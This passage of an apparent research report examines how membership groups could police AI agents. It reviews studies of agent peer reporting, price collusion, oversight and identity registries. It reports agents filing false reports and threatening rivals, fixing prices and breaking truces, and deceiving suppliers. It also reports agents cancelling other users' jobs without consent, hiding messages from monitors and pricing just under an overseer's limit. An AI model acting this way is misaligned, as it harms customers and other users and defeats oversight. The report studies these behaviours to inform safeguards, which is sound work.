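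Some of the newest models showed almost no favouritism in live games. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 behaved similarly. But Astra favoured its own side by 5.6 points after reading an invented log in which each group favoured its own members. It was probably fair in the live games because all the agents were copies of Astra and began by splitting evenly, so there was no favouritism to copy. Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

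Nobody has tested with real work whether agents copy one another's standards as they copy generosity. If they do, a group's first members will strongly influence its later standards. Forty auditors that start out careful might keep one another careful, and a newcomer might learn to cut corners from careless colleagues.

### How agents react when a member cheats

Chen also added a scandal to the logs, in which a member of the agent's group was caught cheating. On fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models, agents then gave the cheater nothing, and almost all of them gave up a point to disavow the cheater in public. Claude Opus 5.5 never gave up a point to do this. Agents also reported less pride in their group, but their favouritism towards its other members changed by less than one point on fourteen models.

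The group's reaction affected how its members behaved. When the rest of the group condemned the cheat, agents on the stronger models recovered most of their pride, and fewer disavowed the cheat themselves. When the group excused the cheat, the share of agents who paid to disavow fell to 44% on GPT-4.1 and to 8% on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. A group that covers up for a member may therefore also discourage other members from objecting.

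Agents did turn against the wider group when it tolerated the wrongdoing. In a different experiment, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the others went along. On twelve of the fifteen models, the victim then gave far less to members who had taken no part, and mostly kept the points itself. Chen compared three ways of repairing the damage. On GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism towards the group many rounds later was 2.3 points if nobody did anything, 6.1 after the offenders apologised, 6.9 after they returned the points, and 9.3 after the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. The reprimand worked best on fourteen of the fifteen models. Victims on the stronger models still gave the offenders almost nothing.

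### What if the customers are agents?

Collective reputation can deter cheating only if the other members lose business when one member fails. Foreign buyers of Chinese dairy products took business away from innocent firms, but Chen's agents mostly didn't do the same to innocent members.

This could remove a good deal of deterrence. In the earlier example of a group of 40, a member gained 30 by cheating and could expect to lose 35.6, of which 5.6 came from damage to the shared name. If customers blamed only the offender, the expected loss would be 0.3 × 100 = 30, equal to the gain. The other 39 members would also have less reason to check one another's work. But they would have less reason to hide a bad audit, since exposing it would do them little harm, and a prompt public reprimand might even protect them.

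Repeated failures would probably have a different effect from a single failure, because the agents in Chen's study treated one act as information about the individual and repeated behaviour as information about the group. Even when a prizewinner shared the winnings with the whole group, the agents didn't treat the other members any better.

Chen's result may also not carry over to customers, for two reasons. The agents who judged the scandal belonged to the cheat's own group, while a customer would be an outsider. They also knew exactly who had cheated, whereas Tirole's theory concerns customers who see individual records only imperfectly. An agent that knows only that some member of the auditing group missed a flaw might well avoid all forty members.

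### Agents that report their rivals

A group that relies on peer monitoring needs honest reports. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* simulated agents competing in three settings, where they advertised products on social media, answered questions as rival chatbots, or fished in a shared lake. Half the agents were bad, and in the main version the researchers had trained these on bad advice or insecure computer code unrelated to the three settings. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and under the simplest scheme a single report permanently removed the accused agent.

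In the advertising and chatbot settings, the bad agents filed many false reports, and good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents reasoned explicitly about eliminating competitors, and a few tried to threaten rivals or recruit others to report them. In the fishing setting, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. An agent that overfishes leaves less for everyone, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting the real offenders.

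Code auditors resemble the chatbots, because each would gain customers if any rival, honest or not, disappeared. Shared exposure, where a colleague's bad work would harm them too, might make them a little more like the fishers. But the simulations penalised only individuals, so they don't test this.

The researchers compared five schemes for handling reports. The scores in the table measure how well each scheme removed bad agents while keeping good ones. A score of 1 means the scheme did no better than removing agents at random.

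| What happens after a report | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accused is removed at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| A small language model checks the accusation first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| The same check, but a rejected report removes the reporter | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reports count for more if the reporter has been reliable | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, but each false report costs more reliability than the last | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

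Removing the author of every rejected report did worse than chance among the chatbots, because good agents also make mistakes. The last two schemes avoid this by keeping a score for each reporter. In the simpler one, an agent with *v* valid reports and *f* false ones has a reliability of

*(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)*

An agent with ten valid reports and ten false ones scores 12/23, or 0.52. It can keep reporting at that ratio indefinitely and still be heard. The escalating version replaces *f*, the number of false reports, with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*), where *k* sets how harsh the penalty is. If *k* is 3, the same agent's score falls to 12/178, or about 0.07. An agent with ten valid reports and one false one still scores 0.75.

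The researchers tried the schemes in twelve combinations of setting and type of bad agent, and the escalating scheme came first or second in eleven. Removing false reporters worked best when the researchers had explicitly told the bad agents to abuse the system. A group that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect would be safer with the escalating scheme. The group would still need someone to check reports, and a report of a missed flaw in code is harder to check than a report of a misleading advertisement.

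### Why a mediator did better than punishment

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared a wider range of institutions. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods and had to trade for the other two. An agent could accept a trade and keep the other side's goods without delivering its own. The researchers instructed every agent to care only about its own gains. After 50 of the 200 rounds, they began adding programmed cheats, and there were 16 by the end.

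The table shows the honest agents' average gains, added up over the rounds.

| Institution | How it works | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out the trade if both sides agree to use it | 359 | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Agents cut links to cheats and seek better partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | A program warns, fines and suspends offenders | 318 | 1,288 |
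| None | Agents can only talk | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Agents sign deals with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone sees each agent's score | 283 | 1,105 |
| Adjudication | Victims pay a fee to file a complaint | 206 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent spends 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

Mediation won because neither side could cheat in a mediated trade, and using the mediator was free. Mediation suits goods that a program can hand over. A mediator could hold a customer's payment until an audit report arrived, but it couldn't guarantee that the auditor had looked carefully.

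Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for costly sanctions to free riding, since each agent would rather let others pay to punish cheats. Free riding can't be the whole explanation, because the market with sanctions was already far behind before the first cheat arrived. If agents had just declined to punish anyone, it should have done about as well as the market with no institution. Honest agents may have punished one another, or the extra option may have disrupted their trading. Chance may also have contributed, because the researchers ran each market only once. The comparison also favours prevention over punishment, because an agent programmed to cheat will continue however heavy the penalty.

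The researchers then replaced the programmed cheats with agents running on DeepSeek-V3 and refined the agents' instructions to maximize damage to the mediated market. The most harmful version offered attractive trades as bait and sent messages that cited a real trade but added a claim nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best deals for someone else. Honest agents' gains fell by 13%. Members of an auditing group who exchanged suspicions about colleagues would be vulnerable to such messages.

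Other experiments also give little support for having agents punish one another. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a game in which four players decide how much to put into a shared pot. The chance to punish one another raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens, but it slightly lowered those of the simulated agents, some of which punished the most generous players. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents wrote their own rules in 30 runs and never proposed that members should pay to punish each other, leaving penalties to an overseer instead. A group of agents might do better to use an overseer than to rely on members to volunteer to punish each other.

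The evidence on reputation is mixed. In *CoopEval* (2026), a set of cooperation tests, showing agents a stranger's record increased cooperation much less than letting the same two agents play repeatedly. Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. But *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) reports that experiments in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) found that gossip can sustain cooperation among self-interested agents if they read each other's messages before acting.

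### When everyone is responsible

Shared exposure relies on members looking beyond their own work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that teams of Claude agents often failed to do this, even though they were all working towards the same goals.

In the main task, either one agent or a team of nine wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but the researchers had made it impossible to do both. Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was only about 1 point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. In a second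 task, which involved recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, so a model that does well on one task may not do well on another.

The agents in a team mostly kept to their assigned parts of the program. Teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they noticed. After the researchers allowed for these three differences, the average gap across models fell from 24 points to 4. The same behaviour explained less of the gap in the news task.

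Having agents review each other's work didn't consistently help, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the team's manager.

This casts some doubt on the idea that forty auditors will police each other because all of them are responsible. It suggests that a group should name particular members to check particular audits. Mohsen and Naumov's method can ensure that an agent has the power to prevent harm, but the coders in these teams could already edit the program and often didn't. However, the agents faced no penalty, so the study doesn't show whether the prospect of a shared loss would have made them check more carefully.

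Asking agents who is responsible for an outcome may not reveal how they will act. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs of agents made decisions together, and how they divided responsibility for the outcome didn't predict how far they compromised. The study used only one model, from Meta's Llama family.

### One agent each, or one for everybody?

The members of a real group would work for different operators. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent, but all the agents drew on the same resource, with a single agent that served everyone, in 77 scenarios.

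The single agent produced better results for the group than separate agents did in all four settings. When researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget, separate agents running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent. Larger teams were also more passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models instead cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent four to seven times per run.

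No single remedy worked in every task. In the computing task, adding a lead agent to direct the others improved results at every team size. But when agents placed a shared food order or booked a trip, putting a lead in charge of the final step was barely better than running the task again. The usual problem was that an agent placed the order before reading the others' messages. Blocking the order until the agent had read them fixed 73% of the runs that had failed with Opus 5, compared with 46% for running the task again.

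In a simulated clinic, researchers told agents to book urgent patients for the same day, finish the booking before ending the call, and act on information from a patient's relatives. These few instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

Forty competing auditors couldn't give all their work to one shared agent, but they could let one agent choose which audits to rerun. This might be more useful in larger groups, because fewer members might act without being asked.

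### What agents do on an open network

Moltbook, the social network for agents, provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. Agents there could use downvotes to discourage bad comments, but they almost never did. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments from the site's first weeks.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that posts containing risky instructions were more likely than others to attract replies from agents enforcing a norm. But Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents hardly changed what they posted in response to feedback from the community. Such replies may therefore have had little effect on the agents that received them.

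Platform changes had clearer effects. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day, they averaged 4 actions that day, down from 33. This doesn't show that the agents respected a norm, since a platform can refuse extra posts. A general request to upvote good posts had little effect until Moltbook added it to the checklist that agents follow every 30 minutes. Even then, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and other instructions changed at the same time.

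### Does the agent change, or does its operator change it?

The five main studies differ in who could have responded to a penalty.

| Study | What agents faced | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | Lost points and public reprimands | How victims and onlookers respond. The offenders followed a script, so they couldn't reform |
| *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* | Removal | Whether a scheme removes the right agents. No operator decides anything |
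| Ng and Shen | Fines, lost trade and other penalties | Whether self-interested agents change their own conduct. The programmed cheats couldn't |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | New roles and instructions, but no penalty | What an operator could achieve by reconfiguring a team |
| Paliskara and colleagues | New roles, instructions and limits, but no penalty | What an operator or platform could achieve by changing the set-up |

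The evidence that agents reform themselves is therefore thin. In the shared-pot game, the most direct test, the threat of punishment didn't make agents more generous. There is much better evidence that operators who want to improve an agent's conduct often can, because the right instructions or a named lead sometimes removed the whole problem. But none of these studies shows that a penalty would make operators want to improve it. Membership groups depend mostly on penalties having that effect, especially if Hu and colleagues are right that agents don't feel sanctions.

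Simulations with invented stakes can't fill this gap. An agent values points only because it is instructed to value them, and small changes to those instructions can alter the result. Chen found that rewriting the costly task in plain prose eliminated the effect of shared history on GPT-4.1 mini. An operator who could lose a real $5,000 bond has options that these experiments leave out, such as paying for a better model, hiding the flaw, or starting again under a new name. In the reporting simulations, for example, removed agents could never return.

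A marketplace could test the missing step by randomly assigning real operators to groups with different bonds and penalties. It could then record how often operators changed their agents' configurations after a breach, and whether their next audit results improved.

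## Would membership groups help AI agents collude?

Membership groups would probably help AI agents collude. A group that can make its members do honest work can use the same tools to make them keep prices high. Both require knowing who the members are, noticing when one breaks the rules, and penalizing it. In experiments, AI agents often keep prices high together without being told to. This collusion weakens when there are many sellers or when sellers can't see one another's prices, and a membership group could help them overcome both obstacles.

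Collusion can be explicit, as when sellers agree on a price, or tacit, as when they watch each other's prices and avoid undercutting.

### How patient must the members of a cartel be?

Suppose *n* sellers offer the same service at the same cost, and customers always choose the cheapest. If all the sellers charge what a monopolist would, they share a monthly profit of *π*, so each earns *π/n*. A seller that charges a cent less takes almost all of *π* for one month. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no seller makes a profit after that.

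Let *δ* be the discount factor, or what a dollar next month is worth today. Keeping to the high price is worth

*π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n + … = π / [n(1 − δ)]*

Undercutting is worth *π*. The cartel therefore holds if *π* / [*n*(1 − *δ*)] ≥ *π*, which simplifies to

*δ ≥ 1 − 1/n*

Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, and ten need at least 0.9. If the total profit is $1,000 a month, one of two sellers gains an extra $500 now by undercutting and loses $500 in every later month. One of ten sellers gains an extra $900 now and loses only $100 in every later month, so it has to value future profit much more to resist undercutting.

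Operators of AI agents may not be that patient. If they value next month's dollar at only 80 cents, like the operator in the earlier example, they can sustain a cartel of at most five.

### What records and expulsion add

The formula assumes that sellers notice a price cut within a month. If a seller can offer secret discounts for *T* months before the others find out, the condition becomes *δᵀ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, which is harder to meet. A group that records its members' prices makes discounts harder to hide.

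Expulsion relaxes the condition further. If an undercutter also loses something worth *L* today, such as a bond, the cartel holds when

*δ ≥ 1 − 1 / [n(1 − L/π)]*

The penalty has the same effect as reducing the number of sellers from *n* to *n*(1 − *L/π*). With a total profit *π* of $1,000 a month and a penalty *L* of $800, ten sellers can collude as easily as two could without a penalty. The table shows the lowest discount factor at which the cartel holds.

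| Sellers | Others notice after three months | Others notice after one month | One month, plus an $800 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.50 | Any |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.975 | 0.875 |

The forty auditors in the earlier examples do 1,000 audits a year, or about 83 a month. If they all charged $60 for an audit that costs $40, they would make a combined profit of about $1,667 a month. A member that undercut the others and won every customer couldn't gain more than that in a month. If the group could confiscate a $2,000 bond from anyone who charged less than $60, the penalty would exceed the gain, and the group could hold its price even if members cared nothing about the future.

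The same bond would deter price cuts better than it deters bad work, because anyone can see an advertised price. In the earlier example, the group caught only 30% of careless auditors.

Expulsion is also easier to carry out than a price war, which costs every seller money. Members lose little by expelling a colleague and may gain its customers. But expulsion is a weak deterrent if customers also hire non-members, which is one reason cartels try to exclude newcomers.

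### Customers, rivals and overseers

Professions have used membership to raise prices for customers. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), a couple buying a house in Virginia needed a title examination, which only a State Bar member could legally perform. The county bar association's minimum-fee schedule set the price at 1% of the property's value. The couple wrote to 36 more lawyers, and none of the 19 who replied offered to charge less.

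The State Bar had apparently never disciplined anyone for ignoring a fee schedule, but it had published an opinion that habitually charging less raised a presumption of misconduct. That seems to have been enough to make lawyers follow the schedule. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the arrangement was illegal price-fixing and that the professions had no general exemption from antitrust law. A group of auditors could try something similar by recommending a price of $60 and treating cheaper audits as evidence of careless work.

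A group can also harm rivals by organising a boycott. In the 1930s, the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, an association of clothing makers, refused to supply shops that sold copies of its members' designs. More than 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate. The guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, fined members who broke its rules, and ran its own tribunals. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1941 and said the boycott would have been illegal even if copying the designs was against the law. Auditors could similarly boycott a marketplace that listed a cheaper outsider.

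Members can collude against overseers by hiding each other's bad work. Shared penalties give them a reason to keep quiet, and the group could add another by expelling anyone who reported a colleague to the marketplace. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that agents had coordinated with one another in unauthorised ways.

### What happens when language models set prices

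Economists already knew that simpler pricing programs could learn to keep prices high, but those programs needed long training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) showed that language models could do it quickly. Two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 rounds. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit and showed it both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits. The agents couldn't send messages, and their instructions didn't suggest cooperating.

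The researchers ran this market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices ended above the competitive level with both. One set reminded agents that a lower price usually sells more. The other stressed only profit, and with it total profits came close to a monopolist's. To find out why, the researchers replaced agents' plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agents then charged substantially more. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results hold with the newer GPT-5.2.

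*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether collusion survives when sellers differ from each other or when there are more of them. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, and some were told to maximise profit over a long period to make them patient.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
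| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The effects of patience and of adding a fourth and fifth seller fit the theory. Three sellers, however, raised prices more than two did, though they took longer to do it. On this evidence, forty auditors would struggle to collude without help. The result on data is more worrying, because a group that gave all its members the same price records would remove one of the differences that made collusion harder.

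Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, also found that the information agents receive affects their prices. Some agents read a detailed market history, including the rival's prices, and chose a new price every round. They kept prices high even when the two products were identical, although most standard learning programs end up charging close to cost in such a market. Other agents read only a summary of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds. When these agents played each other, prices fell close to cost.

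The researchers then changed one feature at a time, running each version five times. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing detailed histories with summaries lowered prices most. Agents with detailed histories and visible prices discussed how the rival might respond in 96–99% of their notes, compared with 3–6% when they had summaries and couldn't see the rival's prices.

In the auctions in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), each lot of metal was worth $80 to sellers and $100 to buyers. The sellers, which were LLM agents, colluded significantly more when they could message each other. A membership group would normally provide a channel for such messages, since members need to discuss standards and complaints.

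### Cartels without an enforcer

AI agents sometimes make explicit price agreements and then break them. Reece (2026), a blogger quoting TechCrunch, describes an experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run simulated businesses. Three agents bought drinks for $1.50 and sold them from competing vending machines. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

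Claude Opus 5 was even less reliable. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model proposed or joined price-fixing schemes and broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. It once identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later returned to similar schemes.

These agents had no way to punish a cheat except by cutting their own prices. If they had belonged to a group that held their deposits, the group could have taken far more from Sol's deposit than Sol gained by cutting its price by a cent.

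The tendency to form cartels varies between models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation. But in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the three newer models didn't collude in any of their four games against each other, although all three deceived suppliers. Four games are too few to show that collusion is no longer a problem.

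### Agents that act alike without agreeing

Members that use the same model may raise prices together because the model gives them all the same advice. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses two sellers that rely on one model. The model has some tendency to recommend high prices, and its developer regularly retrains it. The outcome depends on how closely the model's answers follow that tendency.

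Roughly, if the model's answers vary a lot, one seller will often charge a low price while the other charges a high one. The cheaper seller does better, so retraining moves the model towards low prices. If the answers are consistent, both sellers tend to charge the same price. When that price is high, both do well, and retraining can reinforce the advice to charge it. Above a certain level of consistency, the market can therefore settle at either high or low prices, depending on the model's initial tendency.

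Cao and Hu find that setting up models for reproducibility can itself lead to collusion. A membership group might require fixed configurations and reproducible answers so that members' records stay informative, and this requirement could make collusion more likely.

Models may also have learned similar business strategies. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), most of the language models asked to write complete pricing rules chose a high starting price and a version of tit-for-tat, which responds to a rival in kind. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* finds in a theoretical model that customers do worse as competing firms' algorithms make more similar predictions.

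Requiring members to use different models might help, but not reliably. Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, and prices were still 21% above the competitive level. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Pairing a language model with a different type of learning program worked better, with prices 2% to 8% above the competitive level. In the double-auction experiment, sellers running on different models were sometimes at least as likely to collude as sellers running on the same one.

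Violating US price-fixing law generally requires an agreement, so sellers that independently match each other's prices may not be breaking it. But operators who join a group agree to its rules. If those rules required members to set prices with a particular model, a court might well treat the resulting prices as part of an agreement.

### Do remedies for human cartels work on agents?

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes five types of remedy for collusion and explains how each might apply to AI agents. The paper reports no experiments of its own, but other researchers have tested some of the ideas.

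An overseer could fine colluding agents, restrict the tools they can use, or exclude them from a market. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties in simulated markets where two agents could divide the products between them instead of competing. Without rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs. Banning collusion in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. When a program checked the market's results against public rules and imposed penalties, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. Enforcement like a membership group's can thus protect competition if the group's rules require it.

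It is often hard to tell which agent caused the collusion, and an operator can relaunch a punished agent as a slightly different version. A regulator might be able to identify the operator from a membership group's records. Idowu and colleagues also warn that heavy penalties could discourage useful cooperation, such as auditors warning each other about a new type of attack.

Competition authorities often grant leniency to the first cartel member to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel, while the European Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion. One proposal for pricing agents is to compensate the first seller that cuts its price if the others retaliate. Sellers would then no longer be kept in the cartel by fear of a price war. In a membership group, the compensation would also have to cover what the seller would lose if the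 group expelled it.

Agents might file false reports against rivals, or collude and then take turns confessing to collect the rewards. Agents that collude tacitly may also have made no agreement that they could confess to.

An overseer could monitor agents for collusion by keeping records of their messages and prices, looking for suspicious patterns, and inspecting some agents at random. But similar prices may just reflect similar costs, and agents can hide messages in ordinary text.

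Reading agents' reasoning isn't enough to detect collusion either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models' stated reasoning with their behaviour in markets with two or three sellers. The most collusive model openly stated its intention to cooperate, but the rest of its stated reasoning was unreliable. The model whose stated reasoning best matched the structure of its behaviour also kept prices above the competitive level.

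The same intervention does not work on every model. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared three kinds of oversight in a market with two sellers. The overseer could record what agents did, ask them once to revise a price, or veto a price. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, and requests for revision brought DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive price under all three and set its prices just below the overseer's limit.

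**Market design.** To discourage collusion, a marketplace can ask for sealed bids, delay price data, use a variety of models, and make it easy for new sellers to enter. Three French mobile operators avoided offering low-cost plans until a fourth company entered the market in 2012. The three then launched cheaper brands to compete. Results from Bichler and colleagues also support hiding sellers' prices from their rivals.

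Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents changing pseudonyms so that they can't form stable partnerships. That would make it hard for agents to build a reputation, which is what a membership group is for. A better compromise would be to publish members' audit results under their own names but keep each member's bids secret from the others. Agents might still find ways to signal to each other, for instance by timing their bids, and less information about prices can make it harder for customers to compare sellers.

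People who run or profit from the agents shouldn't control investigations of collusion. Idowu and colleagues also recommend auditing from outside, rotating overseers regularly, introducing new systems gradually, and giving humans a way to shut agents down. If an outsider held members' bonds, the group also couldn't confiscate a member's bond for cutting its price.

People can't review millions of transactions a day, and automated overseers might have blind spots or collude with the agents they oversee. Human overseers also need real power to reverse the group's decisions, as the Supreme Court required in the case of North Carolina's dentists.

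### When competitors agree to be careful

A group might defend a restriction on competition by arguing that it makes members' work safer. The National Society of Professional Engineers did this when it banned members from competing on price, on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978. An auditing group that set a minimum price to protect quality would probably face the same objection. Courts tend to be more open to technical standards, such as a list of checks that every audit must include, and usually weigh their benefits against the harm to competition.

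In a related claim, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

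The lawsuit shows what customers may argue, but a court might not agree. Public statements are also weaker evidence of an agreement than a membership group's written rules. If the forty auditors adopted a rule limiting each of them to 20 audits a year, to give everyone time to be careful, customers wouldn't have to prove that an agreement existed, and the group would have to justify the limit.

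## How would a group admit, watch, punish and expel AI agents?

A group would do better to admit operators than agents, and to keep a register of the configurations each operator uses. It could then test every configuration, check members' work by hiding faulty programs among their real jobs, and fine or expel an operator whose agent does bad work. By late 2026, tools for proving who runs an agent included draft standards, working code and a national system in China, but none of them shows whether the agent does good work.

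Suppose an agent named Wren applies for a vacant place among the forty auditors. It does 50 jobs a month, far more than the small auditors in earlier examples, but charges the same $50 per job and makes the same $10 profit on each.

### What exactly is the member?

"Wren" could mean four different things, and each gives an offender a different way out.

| If the member is | An offender escapes by | Who might suffer unfairly |
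|---|---|---|
| The model | Switching to another model | Every other operator that uses the model |
| The configuration | Changing an instruction or a tool | Anyone who innocently copied it |
| The running instance | Ending it and starting another | Hardly anyone |
| The operator | Applying through another person or company | Customers of the operator's other agents |

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an instance as a model and its supporting software set up for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. Identifying instances helps trace who did a job, but punishing an instance has little point when it may be gone in a moment. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) want identity systems to work for agents that last 20 milliseconds and for those that last 20 years.

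Of the operator, the configuration and the instance, only the operator has money to lose and can't be copied. But the operator's name is little guide to the quality of Wren's work, so the group needs to record all three. The operator is the member and is responsible for what happens, the configuration passes the test, and the instance signs each job.

The group also has to decide which changes create a new configuration. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an agent as a model plus surrounding software, including a "harness" that turns the model's output into actions. A new harness could change Wren's work as much as a new model, so the register should list the harness, along with the instructions and tools. But Wren's memory changes with every job, and treating each change as a new configuration would require 50 new tests a month, so the group should log the memory instead.

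### Who answers for Wren?

Chan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of proof that an agent ID can hold. Identity binding checks who a person or company is and links them to an agent, without necessarily making their name public. Certification is a claim about the agent, such as which tools it can use, and the certifier can later withdraw it.

Agent Name Service (ANS) links an agent to a web domain. Under the draft *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a registration authority checks that Wren's operator controls the domain. It then issues one certificate for the server and another for a name that includes Wren's version number. It records each registration or change in a log that allows additions but no deletions. According to GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale*, even a minor update gives an agent a new name, and the registry immediately revokes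 the old version's certificate.

This would give the group a public history of only those versions of Wren that the operator declares. An operator who secretly switches to a cheaper model keeps the old name. Anyone can buy a domain, so controlling one doesn't prove who the operator is. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* acknowledges that applications must still decide what an agent may do, and describes the specifications as drafts.

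The main standards bodies for the web and the internet are working on related problems. The World Wide Web Consortium hosts the Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group, which was proposed in April 2026. The group plans to write specifications for linking agents to the organisations that control them and for revoking credentials. Hosting the group doesn't mean the consortium endorses its work.

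An Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group is reconsidering OAuth, the system that lets an app use someone's account without their password. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) stresses that the proposals under discussion aren't yet standards. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds less duplication between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) than one might expect.

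After an IETF meeting, Flanagan (2026) pointed out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that standards writers haven't always distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. It is also unclear what a service needs to know about a subagent, which another agent creates to do part of a task. Flanagan adds that knowing which software sent a request does very little to help a service decide whether to allow it, and that identifiers could let companies piece together a user's private affairs.

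Hadfield and colleagues propose a form of registration similar to a licence plate. Wren would carry a pseudonym, and a registry would record the person or company behind it. Customers could ignore the pseudonym, check that it exists, or ask for more information from Wren's profile, which would list its model, the tests it has taken and its permissions. The profile would work well in a group's register, but someone would still have to check that it was accurate.

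### China's accountable but anonymous agents

In June 2026, China released seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, find one another, work together and call tools (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) covers the same framework.

A separate Chinese system tries to make operators traceable without revealing who they are. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a person proves their identity once to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives another state body, the State Information Center, a reference number without a name, and the Center links that number to the agent's cryptographic key. The agent can then show customers that a verified person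 operates it without naming that person.

The ministry can identify only the person and the Center only the agent, so connecting them requires a legal authority that can compel both. He and colleagues, some of whom work for bodies involved in the system, admit that this protection depends on institutions, not mathematics, because one state controls both the ministry and the Center. Registration is voluntary. Their paper was written before the launch, which was then planned for the third quarter of 2026.

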